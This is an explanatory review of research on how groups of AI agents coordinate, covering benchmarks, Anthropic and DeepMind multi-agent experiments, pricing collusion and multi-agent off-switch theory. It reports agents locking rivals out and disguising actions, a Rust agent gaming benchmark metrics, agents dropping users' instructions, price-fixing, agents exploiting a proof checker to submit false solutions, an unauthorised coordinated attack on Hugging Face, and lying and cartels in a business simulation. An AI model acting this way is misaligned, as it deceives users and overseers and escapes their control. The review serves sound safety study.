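A fair test would need to include human partners as well as agents with different architectures, goals and developers. Several groups could build agents for the same task without seeing one another's work, and an independent group could keep some of those agents hidden until the test. The task should have at least two equally good conventions, since otherwise a skilled agent might succeed without adapting to its partners.

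Partners also differ in skill, so the raw win rate would be misleading. For each partner, the researchers could train one agent to play with it and use that agent's win rate as a ceiling. If that agent wins 60% of battles and an agent that never trained with the partner wins 45%, the second agent has reached three quarters of the ceiling. Human partners can't play millions of practice games, so a comparison with experienced human teammates would be more practical for them.

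Every system should get the same amount of experience with each partner, and the researchers should report its score at the first meeting and after, say, 5 and 20 meetings. Testing MetaMind without the inverse networks, and separately without fine-tuning, would help explain its result.

Differences in goals would probably be the hardest part. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a shared task and may fail if the partner's goal is not one it has learned. Suppose A has learned only the goals "go through the door" and "turn off to the charger", and B is a cleaning robot whose goal is to stay in the doorway. Each time B stops, A has to attribute the stop to one of these two wrong goals, and it may keep predicting that B will move.

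## Do more capable agents coordinate better without a leader?

Agents built on large language models usually have no separate world model of their teammates. A single network reads the agent's instructions, messages and past results and then writes the next action, so any prediction about other agents happens inside that network. These agents still need to predict one another. For example, if two programming agents edit the same file, each needs some idea of what the other will change.

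CooperBench is a test with 652 tasks from 12 software projects. Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models from 2025, succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent doing both tasks. CooperBench attributes 42% of failures between agents to wrong expectations about each other, 32% to broken commitments and 26% to poor communication.

Researchers disagree about whether better models will close this gap. Some think coordination is a skill like programming and will come with general capability. Others argue that taking other agents into account is a separate disposition, which a very capable model may lack. A third view is that groups of agents, like groups of people, need leaders, rules or reputations however capable their members are.

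### Choosing roles without a manager

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) makes the best case that more capable agents coordinate better without a leader. In one arrangement, a coordinator agent assigned roles to all the others, who then worked in parallel. In another, the agents worked in a fixed order, and each saw the finished work of those before it, then chose its own role or sat out. With 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agents that chose their own roles scored 0.875 for quality, 14% higher than the 0.767 scored by those with a coordinator. With two other models, the gains were about 12%.

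Dochkina concludes that only strong models benefit from organising themselves. With eight agents, choosing roles freely raised quality by 3.5% for Sonnet 4.6 and lowered it by 9.6% for the weaker GLM-5. But GLM-5 was one of the models that did better when agents chose their own roles in a fixed order than when they had a coordinator, so its result depended on the arrangement as well as its ability.

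The fixed order is itself an imposed rule. It also means the agents don't have to predict one another, because each can read what its predecessors have done. When agents in a pilot study chose their roles simultaneously, with only a record of past roles to guide them, they often duplicated work and scored 0.503, compared with 0.724 in the fixed order. Another language model assigned all these scores, so they may partly reflect how persuasive the work was to that model.

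### Shared work in large groups

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes experiments with groups of agents running the company's own Claude models. In the first, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Each had its own virtual machine and the same instructions, and all could use a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were valid and new.

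The group, using the model Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws, while independent agents, each assigned part of the code, found 21. The group produced 27 million tokens (the small pieces of text a language model writes), or about 100,000 per flaw. The independent agents produced 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw.

However, the independent agents had to search within the core code, and about half of the group's findings lay outside it. Within the core code, the two methods cost roughly the same per finding, so much of the group's advantage may have come from freedom to search elsewhere, not from communication. The two methods were still useful together, because they had only 12 findings in common.

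Searching for flaws is also easy to share, since one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. According to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*, the most important factor for a team is whether its task splits into independent parts. In Anthropic's second experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository, a task that doesn't split as neatly.

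Anthropic compared five models and three sets of instructions. One set told the agents to form teams, another prescribed the types of team, and the third made one agent the chief executive. The instructions made little difference, and all the games the agents made were bad. The games ran at speeds unsuitable for people, and players could barely understand the interfaces.

The models did coordinate differently. Anthropic measured how many proposed code changes the agents merged into the main version, and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents:

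- Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models, worked on the same files but often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. In groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes and completed few of them.
- Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files.
- Sonnet 5, the newest, shared files and still merged most of its changes.

This is progress, but greater capability may not be the cause, because newer models also differ in how their developers trained them. The convention of avoiding shared files prevents conflicts without requiring much prediction, but it fails when a feature needs changes in several agents' files. The chief executive's groups did no better, so the experiment also doesn't support the idea that naming a leader is enough.

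### When every agent has the same idea

Copies of one model tend to do the same thing in the same situation, which makes them easy to predict in one respect but doesn't help them divide work. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave exactly the same name to their branch, a separate working copy of the code. Two agents picked at random from the 30 would have had at least a 35% chance of choosing the same name.

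Anthropic saw the same pattern in other tasks. When one group of agents was asked to make something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. The agents could talk to each other, yet those with similar projects failed in similar ways. Like the two identical robots at the doorway, they needed something to break the tie, such as a fixed order of turns or different starting information.

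Similar choices can also overload a shared system. In another experiment, agents managed jobs that had to pass through a queue with limited capacity. They soon set up programs that asked for access 30 times per second. In one run, the queue received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,000. An agent that doubles its requests gets a larger share of the queue, but if every agent does this, the shares stay the same and the traffic doubles.

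Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on common procedures. The fantasy-game groups had a forum and still coordinated badly, so a forum's value probably depends on whether the agents use it to settle rules before they act.

### Facts that only one agent knows

A group can also fail because its members don't share or use what each one knows. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three strengths of the first candidate, and each knows a different strength of the second. Each agent therefore sees the first candidate ahead by three to one, but if they pooled what they know, they would see the second ahead by four to three.

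Anthropic gave groups of four agents decisions of this kind about hiring, investment and buying property. In each of 400 episodes per model, the agents discussed the options and then voted. Groups running Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Four agents voting by coin toss would give the better option a majority 31% of the time, so most of the discussions helped little or not at all.

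To succeed, an agent has to see that its own fact might change the decision, and the others have to take that fact seriously even though it contradicts what they all know. But agents that believe every lone report are easy to deceive. In a related test, an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted sources, one of which sometimes lied. When that source lied more often, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

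Anthropic argues that making agents more trusting or more sceptical would fix one of these problems and worsen the other. Mythos 5 did best on both, which is good evidence that a more capable model can weigh sources better. No other model came close to Mythos 5 in the group decisions, but it still fell short of a single agent with all the facts.

### Ability without willingness

Some of the evidence for a separate disposition comes from a game in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten copies of the same model 20 rounds to complete tasks. Each task required four pieces of information, and different agents held different pieces. An agent could request information, send a copy of any it held, and submit a task once it had all four pieces. Every agent had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue.

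A simple program that always asked, answered and submitted completed about 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, OpenAI's o3-mini 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%. Across eight models, the correlation between general capability and success in the game was 0.16. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only eight models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. All eight models date from 2025, so we can infer little about current models from their ranking.

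Yadav and colleagues then automated one half of the exchange at a time:

| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |

The o3 agents did almost perfectly when a program answered requests for them, which shows that they could request information and complete tasks. They did badly when they had to answer the requests themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite weakness. Yadav and colleagues conclude that some models withhold information even though they lose nothing by sharing it. In some of the agents' written reasoning, they also found explicit decisions to withhold information, though they acknowledge that such text may justify a choice rather than cause it.

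A general unwillingness to share can't explain the drop in o3-mini's score. In the normal game, the o3-mini agents answered about 95% of requests, but automating the requests cut their score by two thirds. The agents may have handled the larger number of requests badly, in which case the test doesn't cleanly separate unwillingness from inability.

The effects of the remedies fit the distinction better. Explicit instructions to ask, answer and submit roughly doubled the scores of models that had trouble carrying out the task, and a small bonus for sharing helped the models that withheld information.

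### Three agents with conflicting instructions

Anthropic's most striking experiment put agents in a conflict that none of them had chosen. Three copies of a model each had to convert the same program from Python to another language, but each had instructions to use a different one. At first, none of them knew about the others. They worked from separate virtual machines on a program that ran on a fourth, for up to four hours. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model and classified how each run ended:

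- force, if one agent shut the others out of the system;
- passivity, if all but one agent gave up;
- truce, if all three agreed on a resolution;
- unsettled, if the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Whichever model they ran, the agents soon treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction. They interfered with one another's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing. When an agent's work keeps disappearing, the cause could be a hostile agent or one with different instructions. This ambiguity limits any method of inferring goals from actions, but here a message could have resolved it.

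Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In many successful runs, the agents explained their instructions, apologised, removed the programs they had used against each other and asked for a person to decide.

The 98% describes only how the runs ended. Anthropic reports that the Mythos models often managed to lock the other agents out before resolving the conflict, and that some runs ended by force and then moved to a truce. These results are compatible because a stronger model can be quicker both to find an effective way to shut other agents out and to work out that they are following their own orders. Which it does first depends on whether it considers the other agents before acting.

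That supports the view that considering others is partly separate from capability, but the experiment can't show how separate. A fairer test would be to train some copies of one model to ask about conflicting instructions and leave the other copies unchanged. If the trained copies used less force but performed equally well on other tasks, the difference would come from disposition.

A truce isn't always what the users would want, either. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep the version that performed best. The agent that had been assigned Rust looked for measurements that would seem neutral but favour that language, and its reasoning included a warning not to be seen as "metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, so the conflict ended peacefully but without any person choosing the winner.

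### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

Most people who share a resource want different things but could compromise, so the orders they give their agents aren't flatly incompatible. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, October 2026) studied this case in 77 scenarios. It compared one agent that served all the users with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The team's agents could exchange messages in the main version but had no direct channel in another.

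The four environments were a computing budget shared by researchers, a queue for software changes before a release, a clinic's appointment calendar, and group orders or bookings. The table shows percentage results for two models. The first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the best possible value, and the last two give success rates.

| Environment | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, single agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, single agent |
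|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 | 64 | 12 | 32 |
| Software release | 81 | 92 | 78 | 93 |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked | 70.5 | 84.3 | 65.3 | 74.2 |
| Group order: one user's special request honoured | 44 | 88 | 37 | 75 |

Opus 5's teams did better than Sonnet 5's in every environment. But Opus 5 also did better as a single agent, and the gap between single agent and team was wider for Opus 5 in every environment except the software release.

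The comparison somewhat favors the single agent, which received every user's request directly, whereas agents in a team had to pass information to each other. Paliskara and colleagues also selected the clinic scenarios so that a single Sonnet 5 agent could succeed in 80% of cases. This ensures the task isn't too hard, but it may exclude cases where a team would do better. Users with private or competing interests may not want to share an agent anyway.

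Teams failed in different ways. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing as teams grew. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Agents running GPT or Qwen models stopped or reduced other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did.

In the clinic runs that Paliskara and colleagues could match, Opus 5 teams without direct messages succeeded in 81.0% of cases, compared with 69.5% for teams that had them. Both kinds of team could read shared patient notes. Teams often had information that they didn't act on. When the facts about an urgent patient were spread over several calls and Opus 5 missed the deadline, at least one agent had all those facts by the end of the run in 80% of cases.

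In the group orders, an agent often completed the purchase before reading its messages. Across four models, agents sent the special request to the purchasing agent in 94–99% of completed runs, but that agent had it in view in only 47–67%. The sender could not be sure that a delivered message would affect the decision, a doubt similar to the one in the two generals problem.

### When a leader helps

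No single remedy worked everywhere. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. Teams with a lead outscored leaderless teams at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. This held even when the lead could only give advice. When told to rank jobs strictly by value, leads in groups of four and eight even outperformed the single agent.

Part of that gain may come from the instructions. Every lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the single agent was told only to do its best for everyone.

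The effects of having a lead and knowing the priorities are easier to separate in the software release. In the hardest scenario, Opus 5 teams achieved 65% of the best possible value. Adding a lead without guidance reduced this to 38%, while telling the agents the release manager's order of priority, without a lead, raised it to 97%. Teams with both the order and a lead reached only 45%, but this rose to 95% when a further rule made the lead drop the lowest-priority change at the start. Several of these versions had only about five runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but adding a lead doesn't guarantee improvement.

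In the clinic, explicit rules eliminated most failures. The rules required agents not to offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information about a patient even if someone else had called, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both improved rates exceed the single agent's, but the single agent never received these rules.

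For group orders, letting only a lead complete the purchase made almost no difference. A check that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages worked much better. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes, Opus 5 preserved the request in 73.1% of reruns with the check and 45.5% without it. Sonnet 5 preserved it in 62.3% with the check and 30.3% without it. Written house rules also helped, but agents often broke them.

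The results partly support the third position. Groups needed something beyond their members' ability, usually a clear priority, a procedure or a check at the right moment. A leader helped when nobody else took responsibility for the whole budget.

### Dividing the work into fixed roles

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) tested a division of labour rather than a group without a leader. A planner read the full requirements, an executor edited the files, and a verifier approved or rejected the result. Access controls prevented any agent from doing all three jobs. The test still shows whether agents with formal roles do better than a single agent.

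On average, a team of agents using the model Gemini 3 Flash scored only 0.5 points more than a single agent with full access across 155 tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team scored 15.7 points more on the fifth of tasks that were hardest for the single agent, but about 7 to 10 points less on the easiest three fifths.

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams help when a single agent struggles. Some of this pattern would appear even if teams had no effect, because the tasks ranked hardest include some on which the single agent just had a bad run. Repeating the single-agent runs would remove this bias if one set were used to sort the tasks and another to measure the gain.

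A rule that gives one agent the final say is useful only if that agent checks the work properly, and the verifiers often did not. When they gave a verdict on work that had failed an automatic test, they approved it 49% of the time. Many gave no verdict, and counting those cases as rejections lowers the rate to 22%. Removing the verifier raised the team's average score by 5.5 points.

### Agents in control of shared systems

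These failures matter more when agents can delete files, spend money or change other users' access. Testing each agent alone isn't enough. Anderson argues that a group may lack safety properties that all its members have, and cites work showing that a group can fail to accept correction even when each agent in it does. In the milder case of the computing teams, each agent could act reasonably for its own user while the group wasted most of a shared budget.

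A group can also score well when its agents behave badly. In the computing experiment, runs in which agents interfered with others' jobs usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. If developers trained agents only on the total value produced, they might reward taking over other people's work. Training and evaluation should therefore record whether agents had consent, as well as what the group achieved.

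The shared system can provide some protection whether or not the agents are considerate. An agent rarely needs the power to lock others out in order to edit a program, so an operator can withhold that power. The system can also require an agent to read pending messages before taking an irreversible action. When two users' instructions conflict, it can pause until one of them, or someone with authority over both, decides. Approval from another agent is a weaker safeguard because verifiers accept so much faulty work and copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Anderson recommends monitors from a different family of models.

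Training agents to defer to their peers makes them less likely to fight over a shared program, but also more likely to join their peers in something harmful. Anderson expects that training agents to resist one another could make them less willing to accept correction. Agents should yield to the right people for the right reasons, but this is harder to train than a general tendency to yield or resist.

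The 120 runs per model show how the language conflict ends, but not how often such conflicts will occur. Anthropic modelled the conflict on behaviour it had seen in real use, but made the instructions incompatible in every run and gave the agents enough access to interfere with one another. Anthropic also expects agents in the real world to behave less alike than copies with the same instructions. But if many companies use the same few models, their agents could respond in the same way to the same event.

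Reputation remains the least tested remedy. People remember who lied or broke an agreement, but Anthropic points out that agents usually enter a group with no reputation to lose and no colleague who remembers them. Most of these experiments lasted a single task, so agents had little reason to build trust. Researchers could give agents lasting identities and a reliable record of past conduct, then have them share resources over many tasks with changing partners. Comparing them with groups that have the same models and rules but no record would show whether reputation improves coordination, and whether agents learn to deserve a good record or only to manipulate it.

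## When agents coordinate in ways no one intended

Most of the failures so far came from agents that couldn't work together. But agents that predict each other well can also cooperate against the interests of everyone else. Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups of AI agents into three types:

- Miscoordination: agents want the same result but fail to act together, like two robots that both enter the doorway.
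- Conflict: agents want different results and fail to compromise, like the programming agents with conflicting instructions.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where other people need them to compete or work independently.

Better prediction can reduce miscoordination and conflict, but it can also make collusion easier. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which benefited both players. Two shops that could each gain by undercutting the other face a similar dilemma. If their pricing agents learn to cooperate by keeping prices high, customers pay more.

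### Sellers that stop competing

Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, a model in which sellers of the same product compete on price. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Economic theory predicts that in a single round, such sellers will cut their prices almost to cost, because anyone who charges more can lose every customer to a cheaper rival.

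With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic ran the game without direct communication, the agents could still see a public board of prices, and they matched each other's prices to the penny.

A simple example shows why a public board can be enough. Suppose four sellers each pay 10 per unit, and 100 customers per round buy from the cheapest seller at any price up to 15. If all four charge 15, each sells 25 units and earns 125. If one drops its price to 14.99 while the others stay at 15, it sells to every customer and earns 499. But if its rivals see the new price on the board and match it before anyone buys, it still sells 25 units and earns only 124.75, so no seller has a reason to cut its price.

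If the rivals can't react until the next round, matching is too weak a response, because the seller earns 499 once and 124.75 in every later round. The rivals can still deter it by dropping their own prices to 10 and staying there. A price cut then earns 499 once and nothing afterwards, whereas keeping the price at 15 earns 500 over four rounds. With $n$ sellers and a discount factor $\gamma$, keeping the price high pays if

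$$\frac{500/n}{1-\gamma} \ge 499, \qquad \text{or roughly} \quad \gamma \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

The required discount factor is 0.75 for four sellers and 0.875 for eight, so high prices are harder to sustain with more sellers. The threat fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can punish a price cut made in that round, so all the sellers will cut. Since they will cut anyway, they can't use the last round to punish a cut in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

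To coordinate without promising each other anything, each seller needs only a world model that predicts what will happen after it cuts its price, which it can learn from public prices. An agent that treats the other sellers as part of its environment may simply learn that price cuts lead to low profits.

Anthropic's experiment doesn't show that its agents reasoned this way. Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion on their own, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price under fierce competition. The price level would distinguish collusion from competition, but Anthropic doesn't report it for the version without communication.

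Anthropic links the collusion to the agents' tendency to make identical choices. The same tendency hurt the agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, where they all defected at the same time and lowered their own rewards. Repeating the pricing game with sellers built on different companies' models would show how much the collusion depends on the agents' similarity.

### Agreement without a plan

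Agents can also coordinate without any strategy. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) tested this with groups of language-model agents choosing between two meaningless options, such as the letters k and z. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 under a slightly different title.

At the start, half the agents supported each option. A program picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents' current choices, and asked it to choose an option. The program repeated this until all the agents agreed or time ran out. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority. Because models often prefer one name to another, the program randomly swapped the names of the options during the run.

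Let $m$ be the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. For nine of the ten models tested, the probability that an agent chose the first option approximately followed

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 + \tanh(\beta m)\big]$$

The function $\tanh$ rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call $\beta$ the majority force. At $\beta = 0$, agents choose at random, and at high values they almost always follow the majority. If 30 of 50 agents support the first option, $m = 0.2$, and the next agent chooses that option with 60% probability at $\beta = 1$ and 77% at $\beta = 3$.

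A lasting majority requires $\beta$ to be above 1. Full agreement is harder, because an agent occasionally picks the unpopular option even when nearly everyone else agrees. The probability of this is

$$1 - P(1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{2\beta}} \approx e^{-2\beta}$$

A group of $N$ agents therefore has about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at any moment. If that number is below one, the group soon agrees by chance, so agreement requires $\beta$ to be above roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$. At $\beta = 2$, a group of 50 has about one dissenter and soon agrees, but a group of 1,000 has about 20 and practically never does.

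For most models, the majority force also weakened as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues used this to estimate the largest group that could agree within a reasonable time:

| Model | Largest group |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | at least 1,000, the largest size tested |

Among the four models tested, the more capable ones generally reached agreement in larger groups. The models date from 2024, so the group sizes may not apply to current models.

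To reach this agreement, an agent only had to pick the more common letter in a list. It didn't have to predict what the others would do next or want the group to agree, so the result doesn't show understanding or intent. The same equation describes a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the others. In ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, De Marzo calls the result a basic ingredient of cooperation but says it doesn't show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

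Agreement was much less reliable in a different task. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked agents to agree on a number by exchanging messages. The agents had no preference among the numbers, but they often failed to agree even when none was trying to disrupt the process. Larger groups did worse. Most groups that failed ran out of time or stopped making progress rather than accepting a corrupted number.

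### When conformity preserves a bad choice

Following the majority can keep a group on an option that its members would usually reject. Suppose one option is better and agents have some preference for it, which we can represent by adding a number $h$ to the formula:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 + \tanh(\beta m + h)\big]$$

Here $m$ is the share choosing the better option minus the share choosing the worse one. With $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.5$, if the group is evenly split, an agent picks the better option 73% of the time. But if 90% of the group chooses the worse option, the agent picks the better one only 10% of the time. A large group would therefore stay with about 90% of its agents choosing the worse option.

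A small change in preference can then have a large effect. If agents picked the better option 75% of the time instead of 73% when the group is evenly split, nearly the whole group would eventually switch to it. The group would keep that option even if the preference fell back to 73%.

De Marzo told ScienceAlert that his team's more recent work found cases where individually well-behaved agents settle on a bad collective choice. Reversing what caused the shift doesn't necessarily undo it. In a shared software project, for example, agents might keep using an inefficient function because it is already common in the code.

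The size of a group can also change how its agents behave. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that interaction between language models can strengthen their individual biases, create new ones or reverse their preferences. These effects didn't grow in proportion to the number of agents, so a test with ten agents may not predict what a thousand will do.

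### Cheating and objecting in the same group

*A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (Paglieri et al., 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which agents working on mathematical conjectures spread a bad practice and resisted it through the same shared system. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the experiment involved 100 agents and 71 conjectures, and the agents had been told not to cheat.

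One agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs and noted that the verification seemed "superficial". The trick spread through the agents' shared library, and within 27 minutes the cheating agents had submitted false solutions to all the remaining problems. In total, 14 agents cheated.

About a quarter of the agents objected to the cheating, although nobody had asked them to look for it. They checked the false solutions, warned other agents in messages and on a forum, and sent formal complaints to the system's orchestrators. They also organised a boycott and proposed detailed repairs. But they didn't have the tools to stop the cheating (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*).

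The objectors outnumbered the cheaters but could not stop them, because a few agents could use up every problem while the objectors could only complain. An operator could give objections more force, for example by suspending a method when several agents independently report it. That power would need limits, since a colluding group could use it to block honest work.

This was a case study, so it doesn't show how often cheating would spread in other groups. It also doesn't show how many agents would have found the flaw alone. Running 100 isolated agents on the same problems would give a comparison.

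In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation coordinated, without permission, to attack a real company, Hugging Face. According to Anderson, some agents wrote in their reasoning that they should continue because other agents were taking part.

### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

A group of agents can cause harm that none of its members would knowingly cause. Anderson cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group divided the work into tasks that looked harmless individually and assigned them to separate Claude agents. Monitoring each task separately did not reveal the campaign's purpose.

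Another example concerns corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) studies an agent that can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action. If the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6, acting is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is worth 5 on average, because the person allows the action only when it would help. An agent that is uncertain about the result therefore has a reason to wait.

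Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether agents that wait when alone also wait in a group. An earlier version of their paper illustrates the problem with two countries whose AI systems have detected a cyber threat. Each system can act immediately or wait for human approval. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B acts | B waits |
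|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| A waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 |

Each system does better by waiting if the other is switched off. When both are running, A's choice depends on its prediction of B. If A predicts that B will act with probability $q$, A's expected payoff is $4 - q$ from acting and $6 - 4q$ from waiting. A should therefore wait if $q$ is below 2/3 and act if it is above. Two systems that each expect the other to act will both act, although both would do better if they both waited.

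Agents can fail to wait even when they share a payoff. In an example from the 2026 paper, two advertising agents can each launch their own advert or wait for a manager's decision. Each agent believes its own advert alone would earn 0.48 on average and the other advert alone would lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If both adverts run, they share one budget, and the result is 40% of what the first advert would earn alone plus 60% of what the second would earn alone.

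The manager knows the true values but sometimes makes mistakes. With $k$ options worth $v_1, \dots, v_k$, the manager picks option $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{v_j/\tau}}$$

A larger $\tau$ means more mistakes, and the example uses $\tau = 1$. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a single agent whose belief about its action follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ will wait if

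$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}$$

The limit here is 0.5, so each advertising agent would wait if the other were off. When both are running and both wait, the first agent expects 0.39, but it would expect 0.41 from launching its advert, so it launches. The second agent then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. The first agent now expects −0.10, but it would expect −0.18 if it went back to waiting. Both agents expect less than if both had waited, but neither can improve its result by changing only its own action.

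Each agent launches because, if it waits, the manager may run only the other advert. Separate budgets would remove this risk. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the value of acting together is the sum of the actions' separate values, agents that wait when alone also wait in a group of any size. Even a small fixed bonus for acting together can change this. With the same limit of 0.5, an agent that expects its action to earn 0.4 will wait. If the other agent acts, a bonus of 0.15 raises its expected contribution to 0.55, and it no longer waits.

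These results show that individual corrigibility does not guarantee group corrigibility, but they don't show how often trained agents fail in this way. The main analysis covers two agents that choose at the same time and can't communicate. They answer to one person, know each other's beliefs and don't revise those beliefs before choosing. The advertising example depends on the manager making mistakes. If the manager always chose the best available option, waiting would be at least as good as launching, whatever the other agent did.

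Communication could help the agents agree to wait, but it could also let one mislead the other. Agrawal and colleagues also suggest having agents choose in turn, so that the first can show it is willing to wait. They expect the problem to be harder when several people give orders.

### Are the groups to blame?

Some of these failures may come less from the groups than from their circumstances. One such circumstance is a shared channel, which can spread bad behaviour but also lets agents object to it. DeepMind's objectors could not have warned the others without the forum and messages. Anthropic's sellers matched prices even without a private channel, so banning messages may not prevent collusion. A ban could also remove written evidence that an investigator would need. A shared channel that people can read and interrupt may be safer than no channel.

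The evidence from the Hugging Face attack is also incomplete. Anderson noted in August 2026 that OpenAI had intentionally disabled its monitoring during the evaluations and used models that were less likely to refuse cyber tasks. The agents were probably already looking for ways to cheat when they found each other, so we don't know how much being in a group changed their behaviour. Some agents did gain abilities from the group by using methods that others had shared.

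Training may also explain much of the effect. OpenAI believes its agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work as assistants to a coordinating agent. If so, different training could reduce the risk. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's agents also coordinated without permission. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training but says this needs confirmation.

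A business simulation called Vending-Bench Arena gives clearer evidence that training matters. According to Anderson, Claude agents in the simulation lied to rivals, threatened them and formed illegal cartels after Anthropic trained them to do business tasks and resist hostile agents. When Anthropic omitted this training from Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Training intended to stop agents from exploiting each other may therefore have encouraged collusion.

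### Predictions about larger groups

Anderson makes two predictions that go beyond these results. The first is that many agents may start misbehaving at the same time because they share a model and encounter the same trigger. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least ten fail that day is less than one in ten million. If a single trigger makes them all fail, the chance that all 100 fail that day is 1%.

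Real groups would probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is currently easy to limit. Anderson, who cites their work, suspects that realistic spread is hard to simulate.

Anderson's second prediction is that uncontrolled groups will tend to pursue more ambitious goals than the average agent. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources and so has more reason to recruit others. If 1% of agents have ambitious goals, and half of these try to form a group compared with 1% of the rest, about a third of the attempts will come from ambitious agents. Anderson also expects groups that survive attempts to remove them to be more persistent and better hidden.

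The evidence for this second prediction is mixed so far. The agents in the Hugging Face attack seem to have looked for help after getting stuck, which fits Anderson's argument, and they rebuilt their means of communication after OpenAI unknowingly removed it. But their goal was still to get the answers to their evaluation, and Anderson reports no sign that they moved on to anything larger.
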